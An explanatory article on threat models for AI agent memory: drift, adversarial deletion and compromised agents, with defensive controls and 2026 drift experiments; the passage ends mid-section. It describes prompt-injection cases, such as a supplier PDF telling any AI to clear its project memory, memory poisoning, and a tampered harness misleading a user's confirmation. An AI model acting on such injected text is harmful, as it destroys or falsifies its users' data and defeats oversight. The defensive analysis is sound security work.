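# Threat models for AI agent memory: benign drift, adversarial deletion and compromised agents

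## How agents store memories and three ways the store can fail

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as opening files, searching the web, running code and sending messages. Agent memory is information that the agent saves in one session and reads in a later one. It is kept in a memory store outside the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), so anyone with write access to the store can change what the agent later treats as true.

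Agents need a memory store because language models retain nothing from a session. A model reads a limited span of text, its context window, and produces more text. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls models without added memory stateless for this reason. In the commercial system described in Anthropic's manual *Using agent memory*, each session also begins with a fresh context by default, and any state the agent built up disappears at the end. Longer context windows make more room for information within a session. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), notes that someone still has to decide which information should outlast the session.

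An agent with a memory avoids repeating work and adapts to a user or a codebase without retraining. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes risks alongside these benefits. A stored preference can determine a tool call's settings without anyone reviewing that preference again, and a months-old summary can override newer evidence because it matches the query better.

Suppose that a software team has used a project assistant for a year and that it now holds 4,000 memories, including client preferences, build instructions, lessons from failed releases and a launch deadline. That is an ordinary size, since Anthropic allows 10,000 memories in a single store.

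### The life of a memory

The model reads and writes the memory store through a harness, the software that executes its tool calls and manages its context. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a version built on files. At the start of a task, the model sends a request to view the directory /memories. The harness finds the real storage behind that path and returns a list of files, and the model then requests a file from the list. It can also request to create, rename or delete a file, or to replace or insert text in one. The harness can refuse any of these requests.

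*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a memory's life into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and roll back. The deadline that the assistant stores begins as a remark in a meeting on 3 February. A user might tell the assistant to remember it, or the assistant might pick it out while summarising the transcript. Content also enters the store from web pages and documents that the agent reads, and from other agents. The system indexes each new entry and may compress it or merge it with related ones. Weeks later, when a developer asks whether there is time for another round of testing, a search brings the deadline into the context window and the assistant uses it to book the testers. If the team's billing agent reads the same store, it gets the date too.

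Removal can be a deliberate deletion or the work of an automatic rule. Lam and colleagues adopt one such rule, in which an entry's weight falls with the time t since the system last retrieved it:

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here η sets the time scale and κ the shape of the curve. With η at 90 days and κ at 2, an entry's weight falls to 0.89 after 30 days without use and to 0.02 after 180 days. The system prunes or archives an entry once its weight drops below a fixed threshold. The information may still survive elsewhere. Lin and colleagues note that one item can leave traces in raw logs, summaries, search indexes and shared copies.

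Memories also differ in how closely they follow the original event. A raw record keeps the client's words: "We have to be live on 14 March, though if the audit slips we could manage the 21st." An extracted fact shortens this to "Deadline 14 March; 21 March if audit slips." Consolidation, in which a model rewrites many records into fewer summaries or lessons, might yield "Launch planned for mid-to-late March." Raw transcripts keep both a preference and its later reversal, so the model has to work out which one holds. Extraction can turn a passing choice into a rule. AAIF gives the example of a user who picks Python for one prototype, which does not establish a permanent preference. Ding and colleagues warn that consolidation can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs, even when the summary scores well on overall recall.

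Agents can store the text of their memories in files or, commonly, in a database that searches by meaning. People can easily open and correct files, but old decisions and speculation pile up in them. The database converts each entry into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A query returns the entries whose embeddings are closest to its own. This works well for loosely worded questions but less well for exact names or version numbers, and it can return last year's deadline as readily as this year's.

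The choice also affects deletion. In Anthropic's file commands, deleting a directory removes everything inside it, and the documentation tells developers to reject only deletion of the top directory. If the assistant's memories are all in /memories/project, one command clears them. In the scheme Lam and colleagues formalise, each delete action removes a single entry, so emptying the store takes 4,000 actions.

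### What a threat model states

A threat model specifies the assets that need protection, who or what could damage them, what that actor can do, and what harm would follow. It also includes the designer's assumptions about what is safe, which may be unstated. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), for example, the assets are the correctness of the agent's output and the integrity of its memory store. The attacker is an ordinary user who can send as many queries as the rate limit allows but cannot read or write the memory directly. Success against this attacker does not show that a defence would work against someone with the database password.

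Documents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) differ on whether a threat requires an attacker. The *threat modeling* entry in NIST's glossary refers to attack and defence sides. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* defines a threat more broadly, as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, and includes human error, equipment failure and accidents as sources alongside hostile attacks. Agent memory needs the broader definition because a store can fail without anyone intending harm.

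The harms have standard names, but their definitions differ. NIST's *integrity* entry collects more than a dozen definitions. Some require only that nobody has altered the data without authorisation. An older one requires that the data match the source documents and have not been accidentally or maliciously altered. If the assistant rewrites "14 March" as "late March", the memory entry meets the first kind of definition, because the assistant had permission to rewrite it, but not the older one. The stricter sense is the useful one for a memory store, so integrity here means that an entry's sources still support it. NIST's *availability* entry defines availability as timely and reliable access to information, which an erased store no longer provides.

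Provenance is a record of where a memory came from and which earlier memories it derives from. NIST's *provenance* entry describes a chronology of origin and changes, and W3C's *PROV primer* adds the activities and entities that produced an object. Lin and colleagues ask for a complete lineage, from every originating write through every parent version. For the deadline, that lineage would link "late March" back through "mid-to-late March" to the transcript of 3 February.

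### Three threat models

**Benign drift** is the gradual departure of stored content from what was true or first recorded, with no attacker involved. It threatens the integrity of the memory, and the damage comes from the agent's ordinary permission to rewrite its own notes. In the example, one consolidation turns 14 March into "mid-to-late March", a second shortens that to "late March", and the team misses its date. Neither rewrite looks badly wrong beside the text it replaced. Working habits can drift as well as facts, and Lam and colleagues describe agents that reinforce a poor way of working until it becomes routine. This threat model also assumes that drift does not adapt to safeguards, whereas NIST observes that adversaries change their methods in response to them.

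**Adversarial deletion** occurs when an attacker causes legitimate memories to be removed. This usually happens through a manipulated model, which is one that untrusted content has deceived into misusing its permissions while its harness and credentials remain sound. The attacker usually manipulates the model by prompt injection, placing text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as instructions. For example, a supplier's PDF might contain a line telling any AI system to clear its project memory before continuing. When a developer asks the assistant to summarize the PDF, the assistant reads the line and requests the deletion, and the harness carries it out because the command is valid. The attacker can do this without logging in, as long as they can put text in front of a model that has permission to delete memories. The resulting harm is a loss of availability.

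An injection can also plant false or harmful entries in the store so that later sessions act on them, which is called memory poisoning. As of June 2026, Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warned that later sessions would read such content as trusted memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen et al., 2026), a test suite for poisoned memory, introduces hostile content in one session and has an ordinary user make a harmless request in a second. A filter that inspects one exchange at a time cannot connect the two. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, an essay from the software-security foundation OWASP, the co-lead of its work on memory poisoning argues that memory files are part of the environment an agent trusts and deserve the scrutiny that credentials already get.

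These attacks require different levels of access. Among those Lin and colleagues compare, some require writing directly into the collection an agent searches, some require only sending the agent queries, and others require controlling a web page the agent visits.

**A compromised agent** is one whose model, harness or credentials persistently serve aims its owner would reject. Here an intruder copies the assistant's access key from a developer's laptop. The intruder can then read all 4,000 memories, change two of them or erase them all, and can come back next month. This threatens the store's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The damage spreads when several agents share a store. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a compromised agent writing hostile entries into memory that other agents read.

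### One delete command, different things left to trust

The deceived assistant and the intruder may send the memory service the same request, `delete /memories/project`, so the sender can't be identified from the command alone. The cases differ in the condition of the components around the command. Chen and colleagues divide an agent into its harness, memory system and model. An analysis of deletion should also treat credentials as a separate component.

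| Case | Model | Harness | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign drift | Working as designed, with errors | Sound | Sound |
| Manipulated model | Following an attacker's text | Sound | Sound |
| Compromised agent: stolen key | Possibly sound | Possibly sound, but bypassed | In the intruder's hands |
| Compromised agent: altered harness | Possibly sound | Hostile | Open to misuse |
| Compromised agent: hostile model | Hostile across sessions | Possibly sound | Valid, but serving the wrong aims |

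Calling an agent "compromised" is too vague without specifying which part is compromised, because different defenses fail in each case. If only the model has been manipulated, the harness can still count deletions or ask a person for confirmation, and its event log can be trusted. An intruder with a stolen key may bypass the harness, in which case a confirmation step there offers no protection. If the intruder has altered the harness, the log is suspect as well.

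Published designs differ in which attacks they cover. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a proposal for checking what agents assert from memory, assumes that an attacker can inject instructions and false facts through documents and tools but cannot compromise the signing keys or the isolated execution environment. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory commands, guarantees only that the agent reads back what it wrote. It does not cover injected calls from a trusted agent, so the supplier's PDF could lead the agent to empty the store without breaching the guarantee. OWASP's list of ten risks for agentic applications (2025) likewise puts hidden prompts under goal hijacking and leaked credentials under abuse of identity and privilege.

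Poisoning can keep a model manipulated across sessions, so that from outside the agent looks as if it is under hostile control. In the attack that Srivastava and He describe in *MemoryGraft* (2025), every new session loads the poisoned store until somebody purges or replaces it, with no further effort from the attacker. This still counts as manipulation if the model, harness and keys are sound, because a clean store would restore normal behaviour, which it could not do if a key had been stolen.

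### Cases on the border

Mass deletion can result from an honest mistake. For example, a developer might update the expiry rule and enter η as 90 hours instead of 90 days. An entry last used two weeks ago would then have a weight of about one millionth instead of 0.98, and the system would prune most of the store overnight. The damage would match that of the supplier's PDF, but without an attacker, and it would be far too sudden to count as drift. NIST illustrates the general point with a server outage, which could equally be caused by an attack, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake or a power cut. A recoverable copy would help in each case, but a filter for injected instructions would not have stopped the faulty expiry rule, because no instructions were injected.

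The reverse mistake, taking an attack for benign drift, is harder to resolve. Srivastava and He's attacker adds only a few poisoned records to many genuine ones, so the store looks statistically normal, and words them to resemble common queries so that the agent still retrieves them. The agent copies them as past successes and its habits shift. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* includes a form of drift that needs no false records, in which biased sources slowly fill the memory with unrepresentative experience. The terminology is also confusing, because *DriftGuard* (2026), a proposed detector, uses "memory drift" for the effects of poisoning too. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists how to distinguish legitimate adaptation from adversarially induced drift as an open question. Provenance records can partly answer it. If every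 change towards "late March" came from one supplier's documents, a good record will show that, but not whether the supplier wanted the delay or was careless with dates.

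## What theory says about matching controls to threats

Which controls will work depends on what the designer can still trust. Under benign drift, the designer can trust the whole agent. When only the model is manipulated, the designer can still trust the harness. Once an intruder holds the agent's credentials, the designer can trust only systems that those credentials can't reach.

### Summaries of summaries

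Suppose that each rewrite of a memory has a 2% chance of losing a particular fact, such as the launch date. The probability that the fact survives n rewrites is

S(n) = (1 − 0.02)^n

If a fact has a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite, its chance of surviving 50 rewrites is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If each of the assistant's 4,000 memories held one such fact, about 1,460 would be left after a year of weekly consolidation.

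The formula assumes that every fact has the same 2% risk of being lost at each rewrite, regardless of what happened in earlier ones. Real facts probably differ. If half of them were never at risk and the other half had a 4% risk, the average risk at the first rewrite would still be 2%, but 56% of the facts would survive 50 rewrites instead of 36%, because the average risk would fall as the vulnerable facts were lost. One error can also make another more likely. If a summary has lost the reason for a date, the next rewrite is more likely to drop the date, and in that case 36% is too high. Finding the real loss rate requires experiments.

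The formula also assumes that a lost fact is gone for good, and this assumption matters more for the choice of control. It holds if each rewrite reads only the previous version. If each rewrite starts from the original records instead, only the latest one can have dropped the fact, so the chance of finding it is 98% however many rewrites came before. Returning to the originals at every tenth rewrite takes less work and still keeps survival at about 82% or better.

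Lam and colleagues build a version of this idea into a design called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM). They distinguish three types of drift:

- **Semantic drift** distorts a fact. In their example, a liking for mildly spicy food becomes a love of very spicy food after a few summaries, and the agent suggests ghost pepper wings.
- **Procedural drift** entrenches a bad method, such as a convoluted workaround for a simple software call.
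- **Goal drift** moves the agent's behaviour away from its original instructions as biases build up in its memory.

The original records are most useful against the first type. They show what the user said about spicy food, but an accurate record of last spring's workaround does not show that a simpler call exists. For procedures, Lam and colleagues propose verifying the stored rules, and for goals, keeping roles separate.

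SSGM places a layer of software between the agent and its memory store. A write gate rejects proposed updates that contradict a protected set of core facts. A read gate withholds entries that the requester isn't allowed to see, that lack a trusted signature or that have gone unused for too long. The system also keeps an append-only ledger of raw observations alongside the editable memory. A reconciliation step periodically replays the ledger and uses it to correct the editable memory.

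The write gate alone would probably not have preserved the exact launch date. "Mid-to-late March" is vaguer than 14 March but does not contradict it, so the update would pass. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the gate can also reject a genuine change. If 14 March is a core fact and the client moves the launch to the 21st, the correct date looks like an error. Reconciliation handles both cases better because the ledger holds everything the client said, but the model still has to determine which statement is current.

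Lam and colleagues give a theorem in support of reconciliation. They measure drift as

δ = 1 − cosine similarity (current memory, true record)

where the similarity is between the two embeddings. If each rewrite adds at most ε to the drift, then T rewrites add at most Tε. If the system reconciles every N rewrites, the drift stays below about Nε, plus whatever error reconciliation leaves behind. With ε at 0.001, 500 rewrites and reconciliation every 20, the two limits are 0.5 and 0.02.

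That result depends mostly on the assumption that reconciliation always brings the memory back to within a fixed distance of the truth. The assumption would fail if the ledger had gaps or the model misread it. The result also requires ε to be the increase in distance from the true record. If a checker instead compares each version only with its predecessor and allows a difference of 0.001, ten such steps in the same direction can produce a drift of about 0.098, not 0.01, because cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the angle between two embeddings. This is how "late March" went undetected. Exact values such as dates also need an exact comparison, because the embeddings for "14 March" and "15 March" may be almost identical. SSGM is a conceptual design, and Lam and colleagues propose bounded drift as a hypothesis for experiments to test.

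### Slowing a mass deletion

SSGM's write rule adds whatever passes the gate to the existing memory, and it has no term for deletion requests. Adversarial deletion therefore needs its own control, and the obvious one is a limit on how fast entries can be deleted.

Suppose that the harness allows 20 deletions an hour and that somebody notices an attack after six hours. The assistant can lose at most 20 × 6 = 120 memories, or 3% of its 4,000. More generally:

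loss ≤ deletion rate × (time to detect + time to stop)

If the team takes another two hours to cut off the assistant's access, the limit rises to 160.

A deletion limit only works if the harness counts deleted memories rather than commands, since one command can delete a whole directory. The harness also needs one count for the entire store, or an attacker can spread the deletions over several sessions. If the count resets on the hour, an attack that begins at 9:59 and lasts six hours touches seven clock hours and can remove 140 memories under a limit of 20 per hour.

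Overwrites must also count toward the limit, because replacing an entry with a blank line destroys it as surely as deleting it. This conflicts with weekly consolidation, since rewriting all 4,000 memories at 20 changes an hour would take 200 hours, and a week has only 168. Consolidation can avoid the conflict by adding new versions and leaving the old ones in place.

Without detection, a cap only delays the loss of the whole store, because 20 deletions an hour would empty it in a little over eight days. The cap also slows legitimate cleanup, so the team would need 50 hours to delete 1,000 obsolete notes. And it limits how many memories are lost but not how valuable they are, so the first 120 deleted could include every client deadline.

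A cap on deletions works without anyone having to judge why they are happening. It would have slowed the faulty expiry rule that used hours instead of days, provided that automatic pruning counted toward the cap. It does nothing against drift, which spoils a few entries at a time and never reaches the limit.

Two older integrity models aim to prevent the bad change altogether. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model assigns an integrity level to every program and every piece of data. In its strict form, a program may read only data at or above its own level and write only data at or below it. A looser variant lets a program read anything, but the program then drops to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Under that variant, the assistant would lose its right to change project memory as soon as it opened the supplier's PDF, so the hidden instruction would fail even if no filter had recognised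 it. But the assistant could not save a true fact from the PDF either, until something more trusted had approved it. Biba's model also does not prevent drift, in which a trusted program rewrites trusted data.

David Clark and David Wilson proposed the other model in 1987. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that earlier work had favoured the defence establishment's need for secrecy over businesses' need for integrity. Their policy combines well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction changes data only through an approved procedure that keeps the data valid. For the launch date, the procedure could catch the drift that Biba's levels miss by refusing any rewrite that lacks an exact date and a link to the transcript.

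Separation of duties means that one party requests a sensitive change and another approves it. Two calls to the same model do not separate duties if both have the supplier's PDF in their context.

### How long to keep old copies

A cap limits the damage, but only an old copy can undo it. The copy has to outlast the time it takes to discover the damage (D) and the time it takes to respond (R), so the retention window W must satisfy

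W > D + R

The same rule applies to drift and deletion, but drift can require a much longer window. If the team discovers a deletion after six hours and needs a 60-hour weekend to respond, a three-day window is enough. Now suppose the assistant first blurs the launch date on 10 February, and the team notices on 14 March, 32 days later, then takes three more days to trace the error. With a 30-day window, which would have been ample for the deletion, the entry with the right date would already be gone.

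Some systems might keep a fixed number of versions instead of keeping versions for a fixed period, which protects less well against an attacker. If the assistant rewrites an entry once a week, ten versions last ten weeks, but an attacker can push out all ten in a minute by rewriting the entry ten times.

The hard part with drift is D, because nobody complains about a damaged memory until somebody uses it. Mary Baker and colleagues argued in 2006 that digital archives have to check their copies regularly, because some storage faults stay hidden until someone reads the data. The assistant's memories need regular checks for the same reason. If the team compares every memory with its source every 90 days, an error goes unnoticed for 45 days on average and 90 at worst, and the window has to cover the worst case.

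Baker and colleagues also stressed that copies protect each other only if they do not fail for the same reason. A compromised agent, for example, could damage two copies if the same password opens both.

### Copies and logs that the agent cannot reach

The intruder who has copied the assistant's access key can erase the memories and every old version in the same minute if that key can also delete backups or cut a 90-day retention window to zero. If the intruder can edit the log, it is no longer evidence of what happened. Access to the recovery copy and the log must therefore require credentials that the agent, its harness and the computer they run on do not hold. The memory service must also enforce the deletion cap instead of the harness, because an intruder with a stolen key may bypass the harness.

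Strunk, Goodson and colleagues worked out this separation for disks in *Self-Securing Storage* (2000). They assumed that an intruder could take over a computer's entire operating system, so their storage device logs every request and keeps the previous version at every change, regardless of the commands the computer sends. The device normally deletes old versions only after a guaranteed window has passed. Erasing part of the history or changing the window requires separate administrative access, such as a physical switch on the device or a well-protected cryptographic key.

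The device keeps everything because it cannot rely on the computer to identify what is important. Strunk and colleagues warn that almost any rule for selectively pruning versions gives an intruder a way to hide what they did. Regular snapshots have a similar weakness, since a nightly snapshot misses a memory that the assistant writes in the morning and the intruder deletes in the afternoon.

In their prototype, the log slowed two application benchmarks by 1% to 3%. They estimated that 10 gigabytes would hold more than 70 days of changes for a file server that wrote 143 megabytes a day. Text memories need much less space. If the assistant's 4,000 memories average one kilobyte and it rewrites all of them daily, it produces four megabytes a day. At that rate, 10 gigabytes would last almost seven years, so storage space is a poor reason for a short window in ordinary use.

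An attacker can change that by flooding the device with junk. At one megabyte a second, 10 gigabytes fill up in less than three hours. Strunk and colleagues considered three responses to a full device and rejected each of them:

- Discarding the oldest versions destroys the data that recovery needs.
- Ceasing to keep versions hides what the intruder does next.
- Refusing further writes locks out legitimate users.

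One proposal is to slow down any machine that appears to be flooding the device with writes, so that a person can step in before the space runs out. The device can guarantee 30 days of history in 10 gigabytes only if it limits total writes to about 333 megabytes a day.

The log raises a further problem if the machine that writes it may fall into hostile hands. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a method to protect the entries made before that happens. The logging machine begins by sharing a secret key, A₀, with a trusted computer. For each entry j it then does three things:

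1. It computes a fingerprint of the new entry together with the previous fingerprint: Yⱼ = hash(Yⱼ₋₁, entryⱼ). Changing an old entry would alter every later fingerprint.
2. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the fingerprint: Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ).
3. It derives the next key with a one-way function, Aⱼ₊₁ = hash(Aⱼ), and destroys the old one.

An intruder who takes over the machine finds only the latest key and cannot work backwards to the earlier ones, so any forged version of an earlier entry will carry the wrong code. The trusted computer knows A₀ and can recompute the whole sequence to check it. (The full method also encrypts the entries.)

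Schneier and Kelsey were clear that cryptography lets the trusted computer detect a deleted log when the two machines next communicate, but cannot prevent an intruder from deleting it. Preventing deletion takes hardware that can write but not erase, such as a write-once disk or a printer. No method can protect entries made after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine records. Kelsey repeated the warning in a 2006 message quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), saying that the logging machine must be trustworthy when it writes an entry.

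Schneier and Kelsey point out that if a reliable connection is always available, it is simpler to send each entry to the trusted computer immediately. Most agents could do this. Having the memory service write the log itself would be better still, because the service receives every request, including those an intruder sends from another machine with a stolen key.

### Five formal requirements

Lin and colleagues combine many of these ideas in Verifiable Memory Governance (VMG), a set of five conditions, or predicates, on the state of the memory M at time t.

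**Write authorization** requires every entry to come from an authenticated source that had permission to write it when it was written. In symbols, for every entry m in Mₜ, src(m) exists and auth(src(m), m, time of writing) = 1.

**Provenance visibility** requires an auditor to be able to look up the complete lineage of every entry.

**Principal-scoped retrieval** requires a search to return only entries that the person or agent asking (the principal, π) has permission to see. For any query q:

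R(q, π, Mₜ) ⊆ {m : π ∈ scope(m)}

**Rollbackability** requires the system to be able to return its live memory, L, to an earlier time t₀:

L(rollback(Mₜ, t₀)) = Pₜ(L(Mₜ₀))

Here Pₜ applies the current erasure orders and access rules to the old state. If a client asks on Wednesday to have a phone number removed and the team restores Monday's copy on Friday, the restored memory must not contain the number.

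**Verified forgetting** requires that test queries recover deleted content with a probability of at most ε. The tester decides beforehand what ε is, which queries to use and which channels to search.

Lin and colleagues pair each predicate with representative threats. Their pairings do not correspond exactly to drift, deletion and compromise, as the third column shows.

| Predicate | Threats named by Lin and colleagues | Use against the three threat models | What it leaves open |
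|---|---|---|---|
| Write authorization | Poisoning through queries or web pages | Manipulated model | The deceived agent may itself be an authorised writer |
| Provenance visibility | Confusion over sources; imitated past successes | Drift and poisoning | Whether the source was right |
| Principal-scoped retrieval | Leaks between users | Compromised agent whose key has limited access | A key with full access can read everything |
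| Rollbackability | Behavioural drift; harmful content amplified by compression | Drift and deletion; compromise too, if the copies are out of reach | How far back the copies go |
| Verified forgetting | Deleted content that survives in summaries | Clearing up after poisoning | Channels that nobody tested |

Adversarial deletion can't violate the first three predicates, because they place conditions only on entries that are present. If the supplier's PDF led the assistant to empty its store, the empty store would satisfy all three and also do well on forgetting. Lin and colleagues guard against this by adding a usefulness test, in which the agent must reach a minimum task score that it could not reach with its memory switched off. That test would expose the loss, and rollbackability would make it reversible.

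Rollbackability needs some additions before it can do so reliably. The formula requires at least one recovery point but sets no minimum age, so a single copy from five minutes ago would satisfy it. The designer has to add the rule that W exceeds D + R. The term Pₜ is also a hazard, because if the system treats the attack's 4,000 deletions as erasure orders, it will apply them to the restored copy and empty it again. None of the five formulas includes a check on who authorised a removal, so the memory service needs a separate record of genuine erasure orders that the assistant cannot write to.

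The same record of genuine orders helps with a conflict between recovery and forgetting. A soft delete leaves a copy that the service can use to undo an attack, but a test of forgetting checks for such copies too, since Lin and colleagues include snapshots in the memory under test. The service can use the record to purge the copies when a client has asked for erasure and keep them after every other deletion.

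Ding and colleagues also include traceable rollback among the properties a persistent agent should preserve. They reviewed 435 works and found more attention to accumulating and retrieving information than to governing or recovering it. They treat rollback itself as a new target for attack. An intruder who can restore a month-old copy can erase a month of memories without sending a delete command, so the permission to restore needs as much protection as the permission to delete.

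### Accurate records of false statements

A memory can have a complete lineage and still be false. SSGM uses its ledger as a stand-in for the truth, which is reasonable when the only danger is careless rewriting, but an append-only ledger also preserves false information. If the supplier's PDF gives a false launch date and the ledger records it, reconciliation could keep restoring that date after someone has corrected the editable memory. A control that works against drift would then make poisoning harder to fix. The system needs a way to mark a ledger entry as withdrawn, so that reconciliation skips it but auditors can still read it.

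Signatures are similarly limited, because a valid signature proves only that somebody used a particular key and that the text has not changed since. The supplier can sign a wrong date, and an intruder with a stolen key can sign anything. A claim can also gain authority as it passes through the system. If the assistant summarises the PDF and signs the summary, the supplier's claim appears under the assistant's name. Lin and colleagues describe a design by Yedidel Louck that ties a memory's authority to its authenticated origin, so that a summary cannot have more authority than its source. That should help with a manipulated model, but it relies on the software to label origins correctly, which a hostile harness would not do.

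Whether a confirmation step protects memory depends on who answers it. Asking a deceived model whether it wants to delete the project memory achieves little, because the instruction from the PDF is still in its context, and asking a hostile agent achieves nothing. A person can refuse the deletion, but only if the question describes it accurately. An altered harness could display "Remove three duplicates?" and then send the command that deletes the directory. If the harness might have been altered, the memory service has to write the question itself and deliver it through a channel that the agent does not control.

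*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* divides an agent into seven layers, including memory and tool execution, and states a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This limits how well controls transfer between threats, but less than it might seem to, because many attacks cross layers. The instruction in the supplier's PDF, for example, arrives through a document tool and ends as a burst of delete requests at the memory service, where a cap on deletions can stop it without anyone inspecting the PDF.

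The theorem also concerns detection, not recovery. A copy made before a mass deletion and kept out of the agent's reach can undo the deletion, whatever its cause. The copy helps less when an intruder has changed two of 4,000 memories, because the team first has to find out which two.

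## Experiments on drift in stored facts

The survival calculation assumed that each rewrite loses 2% of the facts in a memory store. Studies published in 2026 measured actual losses ranging from about 0.2% a session to more than 40% a rewrite. The rates vary widely partly because the studies count different things as a loss, and partly because some ways of rewriting a memory do far more damage than others.

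### Lessons that made solved puzzles harder

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models good experience and examined what consolidation did to it, to rule out poor experience as the cause of any failure.

The researchers' testbed, ARC-AGI Stream, consists of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. A program generates the puzzles, so the researchers know each puzzle's correct solution and the family of rules it belongs to. The agent has one store for raw records of puzzles and solutions and another for lessons drawn from them. At each step it can keep a raw record, delete an entry or consolidate records into a lesson. The researchers can check each of these choices and trace a bad lesson to the update that produced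 it.

For the main experiment they took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without a memory. The model then wrote lessons from those same puzzles, with the correct solutions in front of it, on one of two schedules:

- In **one-pass consolidation**, it read all 19 puzzles together and wrote its lessons in a single update.
- In **streaming consolidation**, it revised its lessons after every puzzle and went through the set repeatedly.

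With the one-pass lessons in its context, the model still solved all 19 puzzles, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. With the streaming lessons it solved 52.6%, or 10 of the 19, by the tenth round. (The paper's abstract puts the failure rate at 54%, but the plotted result implies 47.4%.)

Both schedules used the same puzzles and solutions, so the repeated updating caused the damage. Each streaming update starts from the lessons written in earlier updates, so an early mistake becomes part of the input to later ones.

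The drop from 100% probably overstates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved. A model that solves a puzzle six times in ten will sometimes pass the selection and then fail the retest, whatever is in its memory. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the model still scored 100% after one pass, but a ten-run replication on 33 puzzles gives a better estimate. In that replication, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 58.5% of the puzzles without a memory, 55.1% after one pass of streaming consolidation and 38.5% after ten, with a standard deviation of about 5 points in each case. The loss is therefore nearer 20 points than 47. Without a memory, the model solved each of the 33 puzzles at least once in ten attempts, but after ten passes it solved only 20 of them at least once.

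Newer models showed the same rise and decline. Zhang and colleagues let a general-purpose coding agent freely inspect, revise and delete its own memories, and measured accuracy over 400 steps.

| Model | No memory | Peak | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

At the end, Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its memory than without it, while GPT-5.5 did worse. A team that tested any of these agents near the peak would have concluded that the memory worked. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points, so longer prompts do not explain the decline.

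When the researchers forced the model to consolidate at every step, it often merged puzzles from different families into one lesson. When the model managed its own records, it took 71 steps and 568 puzzles before it kept examples of all six families. Other lessons lost the conditions under which they applied. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and success rose when the researchers removed only that workflow. The agent's success rate in WebShop had fallen from 64% with lessons from 8 examples to 20% with lessons from 128, and it was also 20% with no memory.

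### Lost, crowded out or out of date

Zhang and colleagues studied lessons about puzzles, which are methods, so they mostly measured what Lam and colleagues call procedural drift. Stored facts, such as a launch date, can fail in other ways. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) built a test called AgingBench to distinguish these failures. It generates long conversation histories between a user and an assistant, plants facts in them, such as a library membership number, and tests recall of them at intervals. The main histories run for 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens, and the facts it tracks for loss all appear in the first eight sessions. A program marks the answers against a key.

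Zhu and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms:

- **Compression aging** occurs when a fact drops out of the store as the agent writes or rewrites its memory.
- **Interference aging** occurs when the fact is still there but similar entries crowd it out, such as the library numbers of the user's uncle and cousin.
- **Revision aging** occurs when a value has changed and the agent answers with an old one.
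- **Maintenance aging** occurs when an operational event removes facts, for example when a different model takes over the upkeep of the memory.

Interference leaves the stored content intact, so it is not benign drift as defined here. The user gets a wrong answer either way.

The experiments covered ten memory systems. The table gives results for four of them, and each cell lists the result for GPT-6 Luna first and Claude Haiku 5.5 second.

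| System | Facts missing at session 50 | Accuracy lost on facts still stored | Outdated answers about changed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw conversation | 0%, 0% | 37, 29 points | 54%, 56% |
| Notebook of short notes that the model edits | 9%, 1% | 3, 3 points | 6%, 4% |
| Summary that the model rewrites after each session | 56%, 60% | 21, 24 points | 13%, 35% |
| Latest session in full, older ones folded into a summary | 97%, 88% | 17, 23 points | 4%, 13% |

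With GPT-6 Luna, the notebook's 9% works out to about 0.2% a session. Updating the notebook changes only the notes that need changing, whereas rewriting a summary puts every fact at risk each time.

The summaries also had to fit a word limit of about 2% of the history. If a summary was still too long after a second attempt, the harness cut off the end. In one history, a line about the user's favourite skincare brand moved from 40% of the way through the summary to 93% as the text grew, and then was lost in a series of these cuts. Some of the loss therefore comes from the word limit, and a higher limit would probably have preserved more facts.

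A stronger model reduced losses only when the model itself maintained the memory. The notebook lost 76% of its facts under the older GPT-4o mini and 9% under GPT-6 Luna, but search over the raw conversation lost 37 points of accuracy with either. Upgrading can also cause losses. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a folded summary that Claude Haiku 4.5 had maintained for 30 sessions, an extra 64% of the facts originally in memory were lost by session 50, compared with a run that kept the older model. A team whose provider upgrades the model automatically could lose facts this way without changing any settings. Saving a copy of the store before each upgrade would be a simple precaution.

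A wrong answer does not show which part of the system failed, so Zhu and colleagues reran the same questions with parts of the system replaced:

1. The agent runs as normal, with accuracy A₁.
2. A perfect search returns every relevant item in the agent's own store, including misleading ones. Accuracy is A₂.
3. The agent receives the relevant passages of the original conversation instead of its memories. Accuracy is A₃.

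The differences give the errors at each stage:

retrieval error = A₂ − A₁
writing error = A₃ − A₂
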